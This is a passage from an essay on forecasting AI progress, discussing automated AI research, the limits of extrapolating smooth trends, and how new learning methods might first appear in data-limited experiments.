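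AI systems might raise it further, depending on what sort of research they can do. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI researchers will be good at improving measured efficiency but worse at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new surroundings. In that case r could stay above 1 for routine improvements while the major breakthroughs were still missing. They also allow that an AI system that only optimises benchmarks could come across a far more efficient way of learning, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

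A smooth trend can therefore mislead in both directions. It measures how much existing methods have improved at tasks they can partly do. If human-level AI needs an idea that those methods lack, the curve may keep rising until such tasks run out, then flatten well below the extrapolated level. If somebody finds the idea, progress may be much faster than the extrapolation, which is based only on earlier methods. Even people close to a discovery can misjudge how soon it will come. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901, after a disappointing season with gliders, he had told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years.

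New ideas don't always produce a sudden jump. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grew gradually with computing power, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024. A new learning method might also start with poor results and improve quickly. It wouldn't show up on charts of the leading models until it overtook them. Forecasters would be more likely to notice it early in experiments that limit how much data a model may use, where a small model that learned new skills as quickly as a child would stand out even if it knew very little.
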